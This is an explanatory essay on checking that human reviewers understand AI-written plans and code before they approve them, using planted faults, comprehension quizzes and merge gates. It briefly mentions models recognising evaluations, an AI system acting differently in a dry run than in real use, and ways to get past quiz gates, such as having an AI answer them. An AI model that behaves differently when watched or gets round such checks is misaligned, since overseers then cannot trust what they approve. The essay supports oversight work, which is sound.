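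Hase and Bansal dealt with this problem by balancing their test cases so that students could not succeed just by giving the correct answer to the model's task. Balancing may not be enough, however. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), AI models predicted how other models would classify texts. The models being predicted were wrong in half of the cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 0.5. Yet on several sets of texts the predictors scored above 0.7 without any explanations or examples, which required matching at least 40 per cent of the other models' mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

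Poché and colleagues think the predictors were mostly solving the task themselves instead of working out what the other model would do. Explanations helped most where the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Hiding the category names prevented this shortcut, but then the best-scoring explanation was one that only revealed the names. The researchers recommend using more cases in which the other model is wrong.

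An experienced pharmacist could take the same shortcut by predicting what any sensible system would do, but they would get the scenario with the new allergy wrong. If every scenario ends badly, though, reviewers will learn to predict bad outcomes. The examiner can avoid this with pairs of scenarios that look alike but end differently. In the table, the first and third scenarios both involve penicillin during a halt at step 25, so a reviewer who gives the same answer to both must get one wrong.

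The examiner can also use the formula from Mayne and colleagues to measure how much the reviewer knows beyond the obvious. If pharmacists who have not read the plan get 60 per cent of the predictions right and the reviewer gets 90 per cent, the reviewer has gained 30 of the 40 percentage points available, or 75 per cent of the possible improvement.

### When a good score misleads

A reviewer can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Someone who believes that the warning program already reads the new database will correctly predict a warning for the year-old allergy, because the system has copied that record across, but will also wrongly predict one for the new allergy. Pairing the scenarios catches this mistake, and asking for a reason after each prediction can catch others for which the examiner has not written a pair.

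A reviewer's understanding of rare events is harder to test. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the move will halt inside the allergy gap. A reviewer who considers this impossible has an expected squared error of 0.0100, and one who gives the correct probability has 0.0099. No realistic number of plans would be enough to tell the two reviewers apart by their scores. So the examiner should tell the reviewer to assume that a halt has happened and ask what follows, instead of asking how likely one is. This tests whether the reviewer understands the consequences, but not whether they take the risk seriously enough.

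If the copy used for the dry run differs from the hospital's real systems, a reviewer who knows the real ones could lose marks for correctly predicting what would happen on them. The AI system may also act differently in the real move than in the dry run if it makes decisions along the way instead of following fixed steps. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models recognised a question as part of an evaluation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive mathematical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone, assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent. A smooth rehearsal, or a long run of successful plans, may therefore be weak evidence of how the system will act in a situation it has never encountered.

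The hospital can keep Friday's answers and check some of the predictions against the records on Monday. That is too late for this approval, and it covers only what happened that weekend. But if the head of pharmacy's predictions were right for the dry run and wrong for the wards, the hospital will know that it needs to fix its copy before using it to test another reviewer.

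## Planting known faults to see whether reviewers find them

When an examiner asks for an explanation or a prediction, the head of pharmacy knows it is a test and probably reads more carefully than usual. To measure ordinary review, the hospital can put a *planted fault*, a known error, into some of the plans it sends for approval. If reviewers stop six of ten such plans, they would presumably stop about six in ten plans with real faults of the same kind. Unlike comprehension checks, planted faults can also reveal when a reviewer understands the plan but defers to the AI system.

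*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that give reviewers of AI decisions deliberately misleading information. Airports, software companies and hospitals have much more experience with the method.

### Projected weapons at airports

Many airports test baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Airports usually add a projection to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the image again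 with the projection removed. If not, staff search the bag. A screener who misses a projection also gets a message, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79 per cent of the items. Screeners with higher projection scores did better on these covert tests, with the odds of finding the real item about 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation in score. But screeners found a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so projection scores overstated how well they would do against a smuggler.

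One reason may be that some projections look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport where screeners normally detected 88 per cent of projections. The screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. A planted fault in a plan could stand out too if somebody at the hospital wrote the faulty step and the AI system wrote the other 39.

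Scoring an individual takes many projections. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, which took 214 projections on average. Screeners saw about 345 in six months. A reviewer who approves five plans a week, with faults planted in 3 per cent of them, would see seven or eight planted faults a year and need about 13 years to reach 100. A hospital can therefore use planted faults to measure how well its reviewers do as a group long before it can reliably score one reviewer, such as the head of pharmacy.

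The average score at the airport also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the stored images. Reusing faults is harder to justify in a hospital, because reviewers can tell one another about them.

### Why the faults have to be rare

The hospital could collect scores faster by planting more faults, but reviewers who expect faults look for them differently. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty showed cancer, which raised the share of cancers in the radiologists' work from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All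 six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary work.

The session also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew no patient's care depended on their answers. That should have made them less careful, if anything, so the rarity of cancer is the more likely explanation. AI plans probably contain serious faults far more often than mammograms show cancer, so the effect of rarity on reviewers may be smaller. Still, a hospital that plants a fault in every second plan will measure how people review when they expect faults.

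The 50 mammograms without cancer also mattered, because without them a radiologist who flagged everything would get a perfect score. Radiologists wrongly flagged 20 per cent of these cancer-free mammograms in the clinic and 27 per cent in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. A head of pharmacy who refused every plan would also get a perfect score if every plan had a fault, so the hospital can include old plans that ran without trouble.

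Planting faults is less promising as a way to improve reviewers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports laboratory experiments in which inserting extra test cases changed how readily people reported a tumour. The experiments gave no convincing evidence that people became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

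### Estimating how many real faults remain

Software testers plant errors for another purpose, to estimate how many real ones they have not found. *Software Quality* credits the technique, called *error seeding*, to a 1972 IBM report by Harlan Mills. One tester plants a known number of errors and the others look for as many errors as they can, planted or real. If they find the same share of both kinds, then:

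real faults in total = real faults found × (faults planted / planted faults found)

Suppose reviewers find 8 of 10 planted faults and 20 real ones. The estimated total of real faults is 20 × 10/8 = 25, so about 5 remain unfound.

The estimate depends on planted and real faults being equally hard to find. If reviewers find 80 per cent of the planted faults but only half of the real ones, the 20 real faults they found are half of 40, so 20 remain instead of 5. Planted faults are probably easier to find, as projected weapons seem to be, so the method tends to make a plan look safer than it is. Ten planted faults are also too few for a precise estimate. Finding 8 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 44 to 97 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), which would leave between 1 and 25 real faults undetected.

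*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) recommends planting errors across all of a program's functions and at every level of severity. It also describes a method that needs no planted errors. Two groups test the whole program separately. The testers then estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the two groups' counts and dividing by the number of errors both groups found. If one reviewer finds six problems in a set of plans, another finds five, and three are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The reviewers have found eight different problems, so an estimated two remain unfound. This estimate will also be too low if both reviewers notice the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones.

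### Finding a fault and understanding the plan

A reviewer can find a fault without understanding the plan. If step 34 compares 500 patients and a later step refers to "the 5,000 patients compared", a careful proofreader would notice the mismatch without knowing what the comparison is for.

Missing a fault does not prove misunderstanding either, though the two often occur together. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 students short texts and told them to look for contradictions, which were always between the last two sentences. In the hardest version, the contradiction came at the end of a three-paragraph text and was worded as new information, and 51 per cent of readers missed it yet rated their understanding at 3 or 4 out of 4. In the easiest version, the text was one paragraph long and the contradiction was worded as something already established,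 and 6 per cent of readers did the same.

Some readers miss an inconsistency even though they know enough to find it. In one experiment in *Text validation*, people judging whether sentences were consistent with a text overlooked almost half of the inconsistent ones. In another, the researchers turned the sentences into direct questions, and people answered the questions about inconsistencies as accurately as the others. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* suggests that readers miss contradictions because they rely too heavily on their overall interpretation of a text. Some of these readers later explained the contradiction away. A head of pharmacy who has already decided that the hospital plan is competent might do the same.

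*Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm* (Winograd and Johnston, 1980) lists a dozen reasons why a reader might not report a planted error, including reluctance to criticise and an expectation that later text will explain the problem. One of the errors they planted, a sentence about a teacher in a story set in a church, failed for a different reason. Some children apparently assumed that the teacher was at Sunday school, so the sentence made sense to them. A fault planted in a plan therefore has to be a fault under every reasonable reading of the plan.

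### Faults for the hospital plan

The most useful faults look harmless in isolation, and only someone who understands the whole move can see that they are wrong. Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, found that one of the main obstacles to inspecting such code was that closely related information was scattered across the program. An examiner can deliberately plant faults that reviewers can find only by connecting information from different parts of the plan. The three faults below concern critical targets.

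| Planted change | Why it looks harmless | What would go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If the comparison finds a wrong dose, the engineer restores a backup made just after step 17 | Restoring a backup sounds like a safe way to recover | The backup is of the new database, made after the conversion, so it contains the same wrong doses |
| Step 32 tests the warnings with an allergy that the system recorded before the move began | The step still tests a made-up patient and expects a warning | The allergy is in both databases, so a warning appears even if the program still reads the old one |
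| Step 34 chooses its 500 patients from those whose records converted without an error message | The number of patients has not changed | The comparison leaves out the patients whose doses are most likely to be wrong |

The hospital should ask reviewers to write down what would go wrong, as Glenberg and colleagues asked their students to do, and score this separately from whether they noticed the fault. For example, a reviewer who objects to the backup because the plan doesn't say where the hospital will store it has identified the faulty step but not the fault. The engineer can also try each fault in a dry run beforehand to confirm that it does the damage the examiner expects.

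A fault's position also affects whether reviewers find it. *First Come First Served* (2022) planted two bugs in a five-file code change to test the effect of file order, and *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports that reviewers are more likely to find bugs in the files they inspect first. A test whose faults always come near step 40 would partly measure reviewers' stamina.

Reviewers may also find the faults that their job has taught them to look for. A pharmacist, for example, might catch every planted fault about doses and none about backups. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an announced hospital exercise on giving opioids safely, staff found or avoided a median of six of eight planted hazards. Doctors were more likely to notice a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates.

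### Testing the comprehension checks themselves

Planted faults can also show whether the questions, explanations and predictions in a comprehension check measure anything useful. If reviewers who score well on the check are no better than other reviewers at stopping faulty plans, the hospital is using the wrong test on Friday evenings.

A little evidence links finding faults with understanding. McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues (2008), in *Checklist Based Reading's Influence on a Developer's Understanding*, had students inspect a program with 12 planted defects and then add an unrelated feature to it. Students who found more defects also tended to make more of the 37 necessary changes correctly (r = 0.56, p = 0.09). But this result came from only ten students, after the researchers removed one who had found no defects. Dunsmore et al. (2000), in *The role of comprehension in software inspection*,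 also found a relationship in two experiments but could not say exactly what it was.

For plans, the examiner can match each fault with a question about the same target. In an invented example, 60 reviewers at different hospitals review the plan with the faulty allergy test, then answer the question about a new penicillin allergy during a halt at step 25. Of the 40 who answer correctly, 26 (65 per cent) had found the fault, compared with 5 of the 20 who answer wrongly (25 per cent). That would be good evidence that the question tests understanding of the plan. However, people who read carefully may do better on both, so the examiner should also compare reviewers who spent similar amounts of time on the plan. Reviewers have to decide on the plan before they see the question, because the question would direct them to the allergy warnings.

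Overall scores are harder to compare. Suppose the true correlation between understanding and finding faults is 0.6, and each reviewer sees ten planted faults. If fault scores are as consistent as the airport's projection scores, with a reliability of 0.7 for 100, the standard formula for shorter tests gives a reliability of 0.19 for ten:

(0.1 × 0.7) / (1 + (0.1 − 1) × 0.7) ≈ 0.19

Even with a perfect measure of understanding, the hospital should then expect a correlation of only about 0.26 (0.6 × √0.19). It would need around 110 reviewers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that. One hospital could not run a study that large, but a developer whose AI system writes similar plans for many hospitals could.

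### Withdrawing the faulty plan

A planted fault that reaches the wards could injure someone. According to *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, software teams often forget to remove planted errors, or introduce new ones while removing them. The paper recommends planting errors only by adding one or two lines of code, which are safe to delete, and removing them all before the final tests.

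The hospital can avoid most of this risk by planting the fault in a copy of the plan. The AI system should be unable to carry out the copy, even if the reviewer approves it. As soon as the reviewer approves or refuses the copy, the examiner reveals the fault, withdraws the copy from everyone who received it and sends the original for a fresh review. Before the move starts, a second person checks that the system has loaded the original. The hospital should also choose a plan that leaves enough time for the second review, since a reviewer who learns at six on Friday evening that the first plan was a decoy may rush the real one.

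Evans and colleagues took similar precautions, giving the added mammograms fictitious names and records, keeping the results out of official reports, and revealing that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal finding. The hospital also has to tell reviewers who miss a fault that it was planted, because those reviewers may already have told the wards what to expect.

Reviewers also need to treat every fault as real until the examiner says otherwise, or they may dismiss a dangerous step as another test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projection. Similarly, a reviewer who has caught the planted fault could relax after the examiner reveals it and skim the original plan.

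Secret tests may make reviewers feel the hospital is trying to trick them, so they should know that it plants faults, but not when. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and the airport's screeners knew their performance was monitored with projections. Penalties would probably do more damage than the tests. European airports must retrain screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some also reward or penalise individuals, but they base these decisions on hundreds of projections. With only five faults, a reviewer who finds 80 per cent on average would miss at least two about 26 per cent of the time.

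The tests could also distort reviewers' trust in the AI system. If the head of pharmacy never learns which faults the hospital added, they may blame the system for mistakes it didn't make, or excuse its real mistakes as tests. The hospital should keep a record of every planted fault and let reviewers see it after each test.

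## Checking understanding in software review

Software developers routinely review one another's work, and AI systems now write much of what they review. Some developers have responded by building comprehension checks into their tools, so software is the field that has made the most progress on testing whether reviewers understand what they approve.

Developers usually propose a change to a program's code by opening a *pull request*, which someone else reviews before the change becomes part of the main version. The request contains a short description and a *diff*, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. The reviewer reads both, may run the changed program, comments on particular lines, and then approves the change or asks for another version.

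A diff shows a code reviewer the actual change, while a plan only describes what an AI system will do. Most code changes are also easier to undo than the erasure at step 38 of the hospital plan. A check that is good enough for pull requests may therefore be too weak for the head of pharmacy's approval of that plan.

### Understanding as the hard part of review

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft as they reviewed code, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Forty-four per cent of the programmers said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects. But only 14 per cent of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29 per cent suggested improvements such as removing unused code.

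Bacchelli and Bird attribute this mismatch to a lack of understanding. Many of the people they interviewed said understanding the change was their main difficulty, and no other problem emerged as clearly. Programmers in the survey said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of these programmers, 91 per cent said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 per cent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which tends to be deeper.

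Reviewers who don't understand a change can still find something to comment on. One senior developer had often seen people comment on formatting and miss security problems. A head of pharmacy who returned the hospital plan with a dozen corrections to drug names would have shown that they had read it, but not that they knew what it would do to the allergy warnings.

*Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) summarises a study in which reviewers most needed to know the reason for a change, and they got it mainly from the description that came with the change. Relying on that description is a weakness when an AI system writes both the change and the description.

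Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud during 25 reviews from their own work. The changes ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines. Reviewers typically gathered context before reading, testing and discussing the code. They pictured the change as an extension of what they already knew about the program, and compared it with both the solution they had expected and the one they considered ideal. Most of the ten had a reputation as good reviewers, so the study describes skilled rather than typical practice.

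An examiner could use the comparison with an expected solution. Before opening the hospital plan, the head of pharmacy would write down how such a move should handle allergy warnings. A head of pharmacy who wrote "keep them working throughout" would have a reason to look for the step that does this, and might notice that it is missing.

### When nobody had to write the code

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) argues that programming used to test understanding, because a programmer who changed unfamiliar code by hand without understanding it would probably get the change wrong. An AI-written change can pass every automated test without anyone understanding it. The person who accepts it can then rely only on their feeling of understanding it, which the illusion of explanatory depth makes unreliable. Spinellis adds that human mistakes vary, so a reviewer who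 thinks differently from the author may notice them, whereas AI systems write code that looks plausible even when it is wrong.

The old check was imperfect even before AI systems wrote code, because programmers could copy code they didn't understand. It also tested authors, not reviewers. In 2025, dkamm's *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News announced a tool that quizzes developers about pull requests. One commenter replied that his company had recently found a bug in code by someone it had laid off. Both reviewers still worked there, but neither could explain what the code did, though its author presumably could have. The hospital plan has no human author, so nobody at the hospital will understand it unless they learn it during the review.

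### What people learn when AI writes the code

The argument that writing code forces people to understand it has some experimental support. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers two short tasks using Trio, a code library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes, and half of them could consult a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested concepts, code reading and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors).

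Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, about 15 percentage points, so the average without AI may be nearer 65 per cent. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Weak debugging is the most serious weakness for oversight, because a reviewer has to recognise when something is wrong.

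Some engineers who used AI still did well. Two had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked, and they averaged 86 per cent. Four others only asked for code and pasted it in, and they averaged 39 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the questions may not have caused the difference. But all six relied on AI-written code, and a reviewer could not have told from the finished programs who understood them.

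The trial tested people learning a library, not reviewers deciding whether to approve a change, and it quizzed them right after the tasks. It also used an old chat assistant. Current coding agents carry out whole tasks, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further because people no longer have to think through each request.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) partly supports that prediction. In its experiment, people who built a website with a coding agent did the initial task faster and more accurately than other AI users, but did worse on questions about their own code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* summarises what seems to be the same experiment, with 54 students, and reports that the comparison group used a chatbot. The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about what would happen if a piece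 of code changed, which are close to the changed-condition questions an examiner would ask about a plan. This may be because these questions included the code, so people could work out the answer on the spot.

Other experiments show that AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study by Contractor and Reyes of 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. A hospital therefore doesn't need to keep the head of pharmacy away from the AI system, but it can't assume that using the system produces understanding.

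### Approving more than anyone can read

Reviewers also have more to read than before. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. Half said they sometimes approved AI-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These are self-reports from people who chose to take part, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicate, completed too quickly or otherwise suspect.

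Coding agents also ask for permission to act, for example to run a command or read a file of passwords. Granting permission is closer to approving a plan than code review is, because the developer has to predict what the action will do. Wu and colleagues found that careful code reviewers were not clearly more careful with these requests. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

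Quick approval can be reasonable for familiar, low-risk actions. But the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported it more often than the others for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey, which is more worrying. A hospital should not treat a reviewer's good record with finished work as evidence that they examine plans closely.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had found ways to read less. They checked the plan instead of the code, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the AI system's summary of its work. Some trusted the system most on subjects they knew little about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

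If developers focus on the plan, it is a sensible place to test their understanding. Oversight may be harder than the interviews suggest, since these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company.

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey in which LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe how well they understood AI-written code. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In answer to another question, 58 per cent said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11 per cent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Yet 82 per cent said that developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand. CodeRabbit, which sells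 AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overloaded, but the figures roughly agree with those of Wu and colleagues, who had no such sponsor.

Reviewers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI systems. When doubts remained, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written one. Fifty-five per cent counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, compared with 29 per cent for a human-written one.

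Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Telling them that an AI system wrote a revision had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which is when a comprehension check would be most useful.

### Quizzes and merge gates

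Some developers now test their own understanding of code changes. Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, describes a method he uses every day at the software company Notion. An AI system writes a document that explains how the program worked before a change, the purpose of the change, and the ideas behind it. The document then goes through the code in a sensible order, whereas an ordinary diff lists files alphabetically, and ends with a five-question quiz. Litt does not send code to colleagues until he can pass the quiz, and he applies the same rule when he reviews their code.

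Litt calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because an AI system can produce changes faster than a person can understand them. But the quiz depends on his own discipline, and he could skip it on a busy day without anyone knowing.

A *merge gate* removes that choice by blocking a pull request until some condition is met. In *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, a developer using the name IslandBytes describes one called Commit Comprehension Gate. When someone opens a pull request, the gate sends the diff to the AI model Claude, which writes three multiple-choice questions about the logic of the change. The gate posts the questions as a comment and unblocks the request once all three are answered correctly, counting only answers from the pull request's author. Authors can try as often as they like, and get new questions only if they change the code.

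PR Quiz, a tool dkamm announced in 2025, works similarly but lets a team limit the number of attempts and exempt small changes. Commenters soon pointed out that an AI system could answer the questions, or that a developer could submit a change that removes the quiz requirement.

Berdy, the engineer at the software company Mergify who got three of ten questions right, built his daily quiz to learn a whole program over time rather than to check a single change. A question he gets wrong can return after three days, and one he gets right can return after 14. Topics he frequently misses come up more often.

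| Check | Who takes it | Who writes the questions | What a wrong answer leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litt's quiz | Litt, as author or reviewer | An AI system, alongside its explanation of the change | He waits before sending or approving the code |
| Commit Comprehension Gate | The pull request's author | An AI system, from the diff | The request stays blocked, with unlimited retries |
| PR Quiz | The person who wants to merge | An AI system, from the diff and comments | The request stays blocked, with an optional limit on attempts |
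| Berdy's daily quiz | Berdy | An AI system, from the program's automated tests | He reads an explanation, and the question returns later |

Only Litt's routine tests someone as a reviewer. The Commit Comprehension Gate tests the author, which makes sense when the author has accepted AI-written code and is therefore its first reviewer. But a colleague can then approve the request without reading it or answering any questions. The hospital would be doing the same if it quizzed the engineer who asked the AI system for the plan but let the head of pharmacy sign it without a quiz.

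An AI system writes the questions in all four checks, and only Berdy's quiz ties the answers to something outside the system. *VibeJam* (2026) offers some evidence that such questions can be accurate. It had GPT-5.2 write 27 questions about websites that people had built with AI, and found no factual errors. But the questions asked which features and functions a website contained. Such questions are easy to write accurately, and they test memory of a website's contents more than understanding of how it behaves. The website builders scored 76 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

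Questions about behaviour are harder to write, and the AI system may lack the information it needs. PR Quiz gives the model only the changed code and the comments on it, and dkamm accepted that adding design documents and the rest of the program would allow better questions. Similarly, to write a question about the hospital's allergy gap, the AI system would need information about the warning program as well as the step that redirects it.

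Shen and Tamkin split their quiz into pages because people in one of their pilot studies scrolled to other questions to find answers in the code shown there. The gate's three questions all appear in one comment, so one could give away the answer to another.

Failing any of these checks has little consequence. Someone who fails the Commit Comprehension Gate can change one answer and try again, and could eventually pass by guessing. That may be acceptable for a tool meant to make authors pause and look at their code, but not for the hospital plan.

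### Whether anyone has measured a benefit

Litt, IslandBytes and dkamm do not report measuring whether their quizzes improve understanding or stop bad changes. Berdy says his design "isn't validated". He believes he learned more from reading the explanations than from being told whether he was right, which would make the quiz useful even if his score never rose.

The best evidence for a gate comes from teaching. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) compared two groups of beginners who built the same program with the same AI model. One group also had to get past an "Explanation Gate", which made them work out how the AI-written code functioned. Both groups' programs worked equally well at first, but when the beginners later had to repair a program, the success rate was 38 percentage points higher in the group with the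 gate. The reported halving of the failure rate implies that about three quarters of the beginners failed without the gate and a little over a third failed with it.

This large effect suggests that a gate can do more than detect poor understanding. But the beginners were building a program and had to explain it, whereas at most merge gates an experienced developer answers multiple-choice questions. The experiment also measured whether people could repair code, not whether they would reject a bad change.

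A software company could fill this gap more easily than a hospital, because it handles enough pull requests for a proper trial. It could randomly assign requests to ordinary review or to review with a quiz for the reviewer, and plant faults in copies of some of them. If reviewers who took the quiz rejected more of the faulty changes without rejecting more of the sound ones, the quiz would have improved their decisions. The company would have to record each decision before and after the quiz, because a question can point the reviewer to the fault.

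### Understanding to verify and understanding to participate

Litt wants to understand AI-written code so that he can *participate* in the project. A project takes many rounds of work with an AI system, and someone who doesn't know how the program works will have few ideas about what to do next. Most people want to understand the code so that they can *verify* it, or decide whether it is correct. Litt thinks this is the wrong reason, and he expects AI systems to do more and more of the verification themselves.

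The head of pharmacy's approval serves mainly to verify the plan. It would still be needed if AI checking improved, because a system can repeat its own oversights when it checks its plan. But the two kinds of understanding overlap. A reviewer who sees the gap can refuse the plan, and one who also knows how its parts fit together can propose redirecting the warnings before the wards switch.

An examiner should test separately whether reviewers can verify a plan and whether they can help to improve it. "What does the screen show if the move stops at step 25?" tests verification and has one right answer. A question about improvement, such as "How would you change the plan so that the gap never opens?", has several. Only questions about verification should decide whether an approval counts, because a reviewer can be right to refuse a plan without knowing how to fix it.

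One of Litt's other techniques could help with both. Claude had written a script to move Litt's website to a new framework, and Litt could say little about it except that it looked right. So he asked Claude for a control panel that let him run the move one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. He felt this taught him about as much as doing the work by hand, in much less time.

The hospital could base a similar panel on its dry run. The head of pharmacy would run each stage on the copied databases and see when the allergy gap begins and ends. The examiner would then need to ask about a situation the reviewer had not tried, such as what happens if the hospital returns to the old database at step 36.

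## How reviewers pass without understanding

Suppose the head of pharmacy answers the examiner's questions correctly. They may understand the hospital plan, but they may also have guessed well, heard the questions from a colleague or read the answers off a phone. Not all of these shortcuts are dishonest, but any of them could let a reviewer approve a plan they don't understand.

### Guessing and clues in the wording

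Multiple-choice questions are cheap to mark, and merge gates use them for that reason. Suppose the hospital asks five questions with four options each and sets a pass mark of four. A reviewer who guesses blindly passes with a probability of:

5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.016

A reviewer who guesses blindly passes only 1.6 per cent of the time, but few reviewers would have to guess blindly. A pharmacist who has never opened the plan can often rule out two of the options as silly. If they can do this for every question and then guess between the remaining two, they pass 19 per cent of the time. The table compares them with a reviewer who knows the plan well enough to have a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly.

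| Check | Guesses blindly | Rules out two options | Knows the plan well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five questions, pass mark four | 1.6% | 19% | 92% |
| Ten questions, pass mark eight | 0.04% | 5.5% | 93% |
| Five questions, pass mark four, three attempts | 4.6% | 46% | 99.9% |

Doubling the number of questions makes the test take longer for everyone, but it screens out most reviewers who are guessing without failing more of those who know the plan.

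Reviewers can also rule out options because of how the examiner worded them. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness* quotes Millman, Bishop and Ebel's 1965 definition of *test-wiseness* as a person's capacity to use the features of a test, or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. ITB Academic Tests' *What is test wiseness?* explains that if two people have the same knowledge, the test-wise one will score higher, especially on multiple-choice tests.

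A reviewer who doesn't understand the plan might still guess the answer to this question: "What happens to a new allergy that a nurse records while the move is halted at step 25?" The options are that the system deletes it, that it is lost, that the nurse gets an error message, or that the new database stores it but the warning program doesn't find it because it still searches the old database. The first two mean nearly the same thing, so neither is likely to be the one right answer. The last is much longer than the others, as right answers often are, because examiners add detail to make them strictly correct.

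*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) measured how well people use such clues. The researchers wrote two 24-question tests, each with four questions for each of six clues, including similar options, the length of the correct option and questions that give away the answer to another question. The 39 new medical students tested averaged about 65 per cent. Students who did well on one test also tended to do well on the other (r = 0.68), so some people are consistently better at using these clues. The experiment doesn't show how much this skill adds to scores on ordinary examinations, where fewer questions contain clues. The results from undergraduates who answered SAT reading questions without the passages are better evidence that it can matter on a carefully written test, though general knowledge could also have helped them.

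A reviewer who has relied on clues usually can't explain why their answer is right, so the examiner should ask for a reason. Wrong options should be as long as the right one and come from real misunderstandings, such as the belief that the warning program already reads the new database. For critical targets, offering no options is safer, though somebody then has to read the answers.

### Trying again

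The 46 per cent figure for three attempts applies only if the reviewer gets new questions each time. If the same questions come back, and the hospital has told the reviewer which answers were wrong, someone who was choosing between two options will get everything right on the second attempt. The hospital should therefore record every attempt and use new situations for each one. A reviewer whose score rises only on questions they have seen before has learned the answers without learning the plan.

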